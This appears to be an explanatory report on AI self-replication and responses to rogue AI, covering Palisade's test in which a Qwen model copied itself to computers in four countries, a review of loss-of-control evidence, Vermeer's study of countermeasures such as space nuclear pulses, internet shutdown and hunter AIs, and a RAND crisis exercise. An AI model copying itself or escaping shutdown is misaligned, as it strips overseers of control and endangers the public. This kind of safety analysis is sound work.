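In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction, taking less than an hour for each computer. If the number of copies had kept doubling every hour, one copy would have become nearly 17 million in a day. Long before then, the copies would have run out of badly protected computers powerful enough to run the model, so the supply of such computers probably limits the spread more than the speed of copying does.

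Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade told the Guardian that people would soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, replied that test environments like Palisade's are often "like soft jelly", as Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports. He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's researchers chose easy targets, which supports O'Reilly's caution for now, but a rise from 5% to 81% between two Claude models suggests harder targets may not stay safe for long.

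The test also measured what the models could do when told to, not whether they would do it unprompted. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an earlier paper that argued that a system's objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more than its ability to copy itself. That is true of danger in general, but copying makes a system with bad objectives hard to remove.

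Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". The two studies they reviewed conflicted, and neither showed a system sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as getting resources and avoiding detection. They stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they did not assess Palisade's test. That test fills only part of the gap they describe, because Palisade's models had no defenders to avoid and didn't have to keep themselves running. Uuk and colleagues also note that responsible researchers may never be able to produce fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. For example, nobody should release a self-copying model onto the real internet to see how far it gets.

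### Nuclear explosions in space

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do if a catastrophically dangerous system had already spread around the world. He considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might take alone at short notice, so he leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres.

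The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires on the ground. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long and possibly destroy the small components connected to it.

However, buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, which would leave 50 volts across the same wire. Masonry and concrete also provide some shielding, and many devices have built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that the only way to know how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off.

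Longer wires pick up more energy, so the pulse might do more harm to the electricity grid than to chips inside a large, well-shielded building. Damage to the grid could still cut off the system's power, but many data centres have generators, which most homes lack.

A strong pulse, over 75% of the peak, would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Bigger bombs wouldn't help much, because the field stops rising above a certain explosive power. The atmosphere would also have to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long that would take.

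Other countries could not tell these explosions from the start of a nuclear war unless the United States had convinced them beforehand that it was not attacking. They might fire back. Even if they didn't, the explosions would have wrecked the power and communications people needed to fight any surviving copies. If people knew where the copies were, they could cut the power to those buildings instead.

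### Shutting down the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the system from spreading and keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

One option is to interfere with routing, the process that finds a path for each message. The internet consists of many separate networks, and each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements at once, almost all of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those networks belong to companies outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically undo the change. A capable system might also find routes through smaller networks.

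Another option is to attack the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. The system has 13 root servers at the top, run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. Having so few operators makes it a more practical target, although they keep nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world. Other computers also store recent answers, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. After that, people would find the internet very hard to use, but an AI system could keep its own list of numerical addresses.

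The third way is to disconnect the equipment. More than 99% of internet traffic between continents reportedly goes through undersea cables, and over 600 of these are in use or planned. Networks also pass traffic to one another in more than 1,500 buildings called exchange points. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within each country would still work. Engineers built the internet with many spare paths to survive failures, and a rogue system could use those paths too.

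A partial shutdown could still slow the copying. Sending 500 gigabytes over a satellite link at 100 megabits a second takes about eleven hours, compared with seven minutes over the data-centre link. With slower copying, people would have to remove a smaller share of the copies each day. But the shutdown would not itself remove any copies, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet. Hospitals, banks and water companies would also lose services they depend on.

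### Sending another AI after it

Vermeer also considers two kinds of special-purpose AI that people could release against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the system needs, much as some programs in Tierra took processor time from parasites. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the system and delete them.

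Both ideas are speculative because nobody has built either tool or shown that it could beat an opponent that adapts. The hunter might need as much independence as the system it was chasing, and then people could lose control of the hunter too. If they restricted the hunter, the rogue system might beat it. Digital vermin would ideally have an off switch, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it.

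The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage could make up for the restrictions, if more computing power does produce greater ability.

Even a much simpler program of this kind, with no intelligence, has done harm. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers to delete another worm, Blaster, and install the update that kept Blaster out. Its purpose was apparently helpful, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

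Vermeer suggests that people might combine several measures, starting with AI tools that hunt the system, then restricting the internet, and using nuclear electromagnetic pulses only as a last resort. The order matters because the AI tools need the network to reach their targets.

He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide. He also argues that governments and companies need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, since a country acting alone at short notice would probably fail. Because there may be no good remedy, he considers preventing such a crisis extremely important.

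These conclusions are convincing for the system Vermeer has in mind, which can survive without human maintainers and threatens people on a large scale. They apply less to a system like the small Qwen model in Palisade's test. Computer owners could remove its copies one machine at a time with ordinary security work, if they acted faster than it spread. His first conclusion also depends on considering only what one country could do quickly. If many countries had agreed in advance to search their own data centres and disconnect infected machines, that might work much better than any of his three measures.

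### Who would people think had attacked them?

Governments would have to realise they were facing a rogue system before they could cooperate against it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran with four groups, about 50 people in all, including current and former US officials. Each group played senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis.

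In the first half, a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computers around the world.

The players wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it.

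A system that spread through other people's computers would make this mistake more likely, because its attacks would seem to come from whichever countries those computers were in. Waiting for certainty would also give the system time to make more copies of itself. If the copies doubled every seven days, there would be twice as many by the second half of the exercise as in the first.

The players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

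Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the exercise. These players wanted the government to have a detailed plan beforehand, backup systems for essential services, and experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model. All four groups also saw a need for international cooperation, including with China. They thought opening a private channel to Beijing in advance would help, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

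The exercise shows what experienced people would want to know and do, but it can't show whether their measures would work. RAND also revealed the attacker's identity to the players in the second half, whereas in a real crisis the evidence might stay unclear for much longer. Two of the groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying machines that could be dangerous, while others feared they would destroy machines the country needed to end the crisis.
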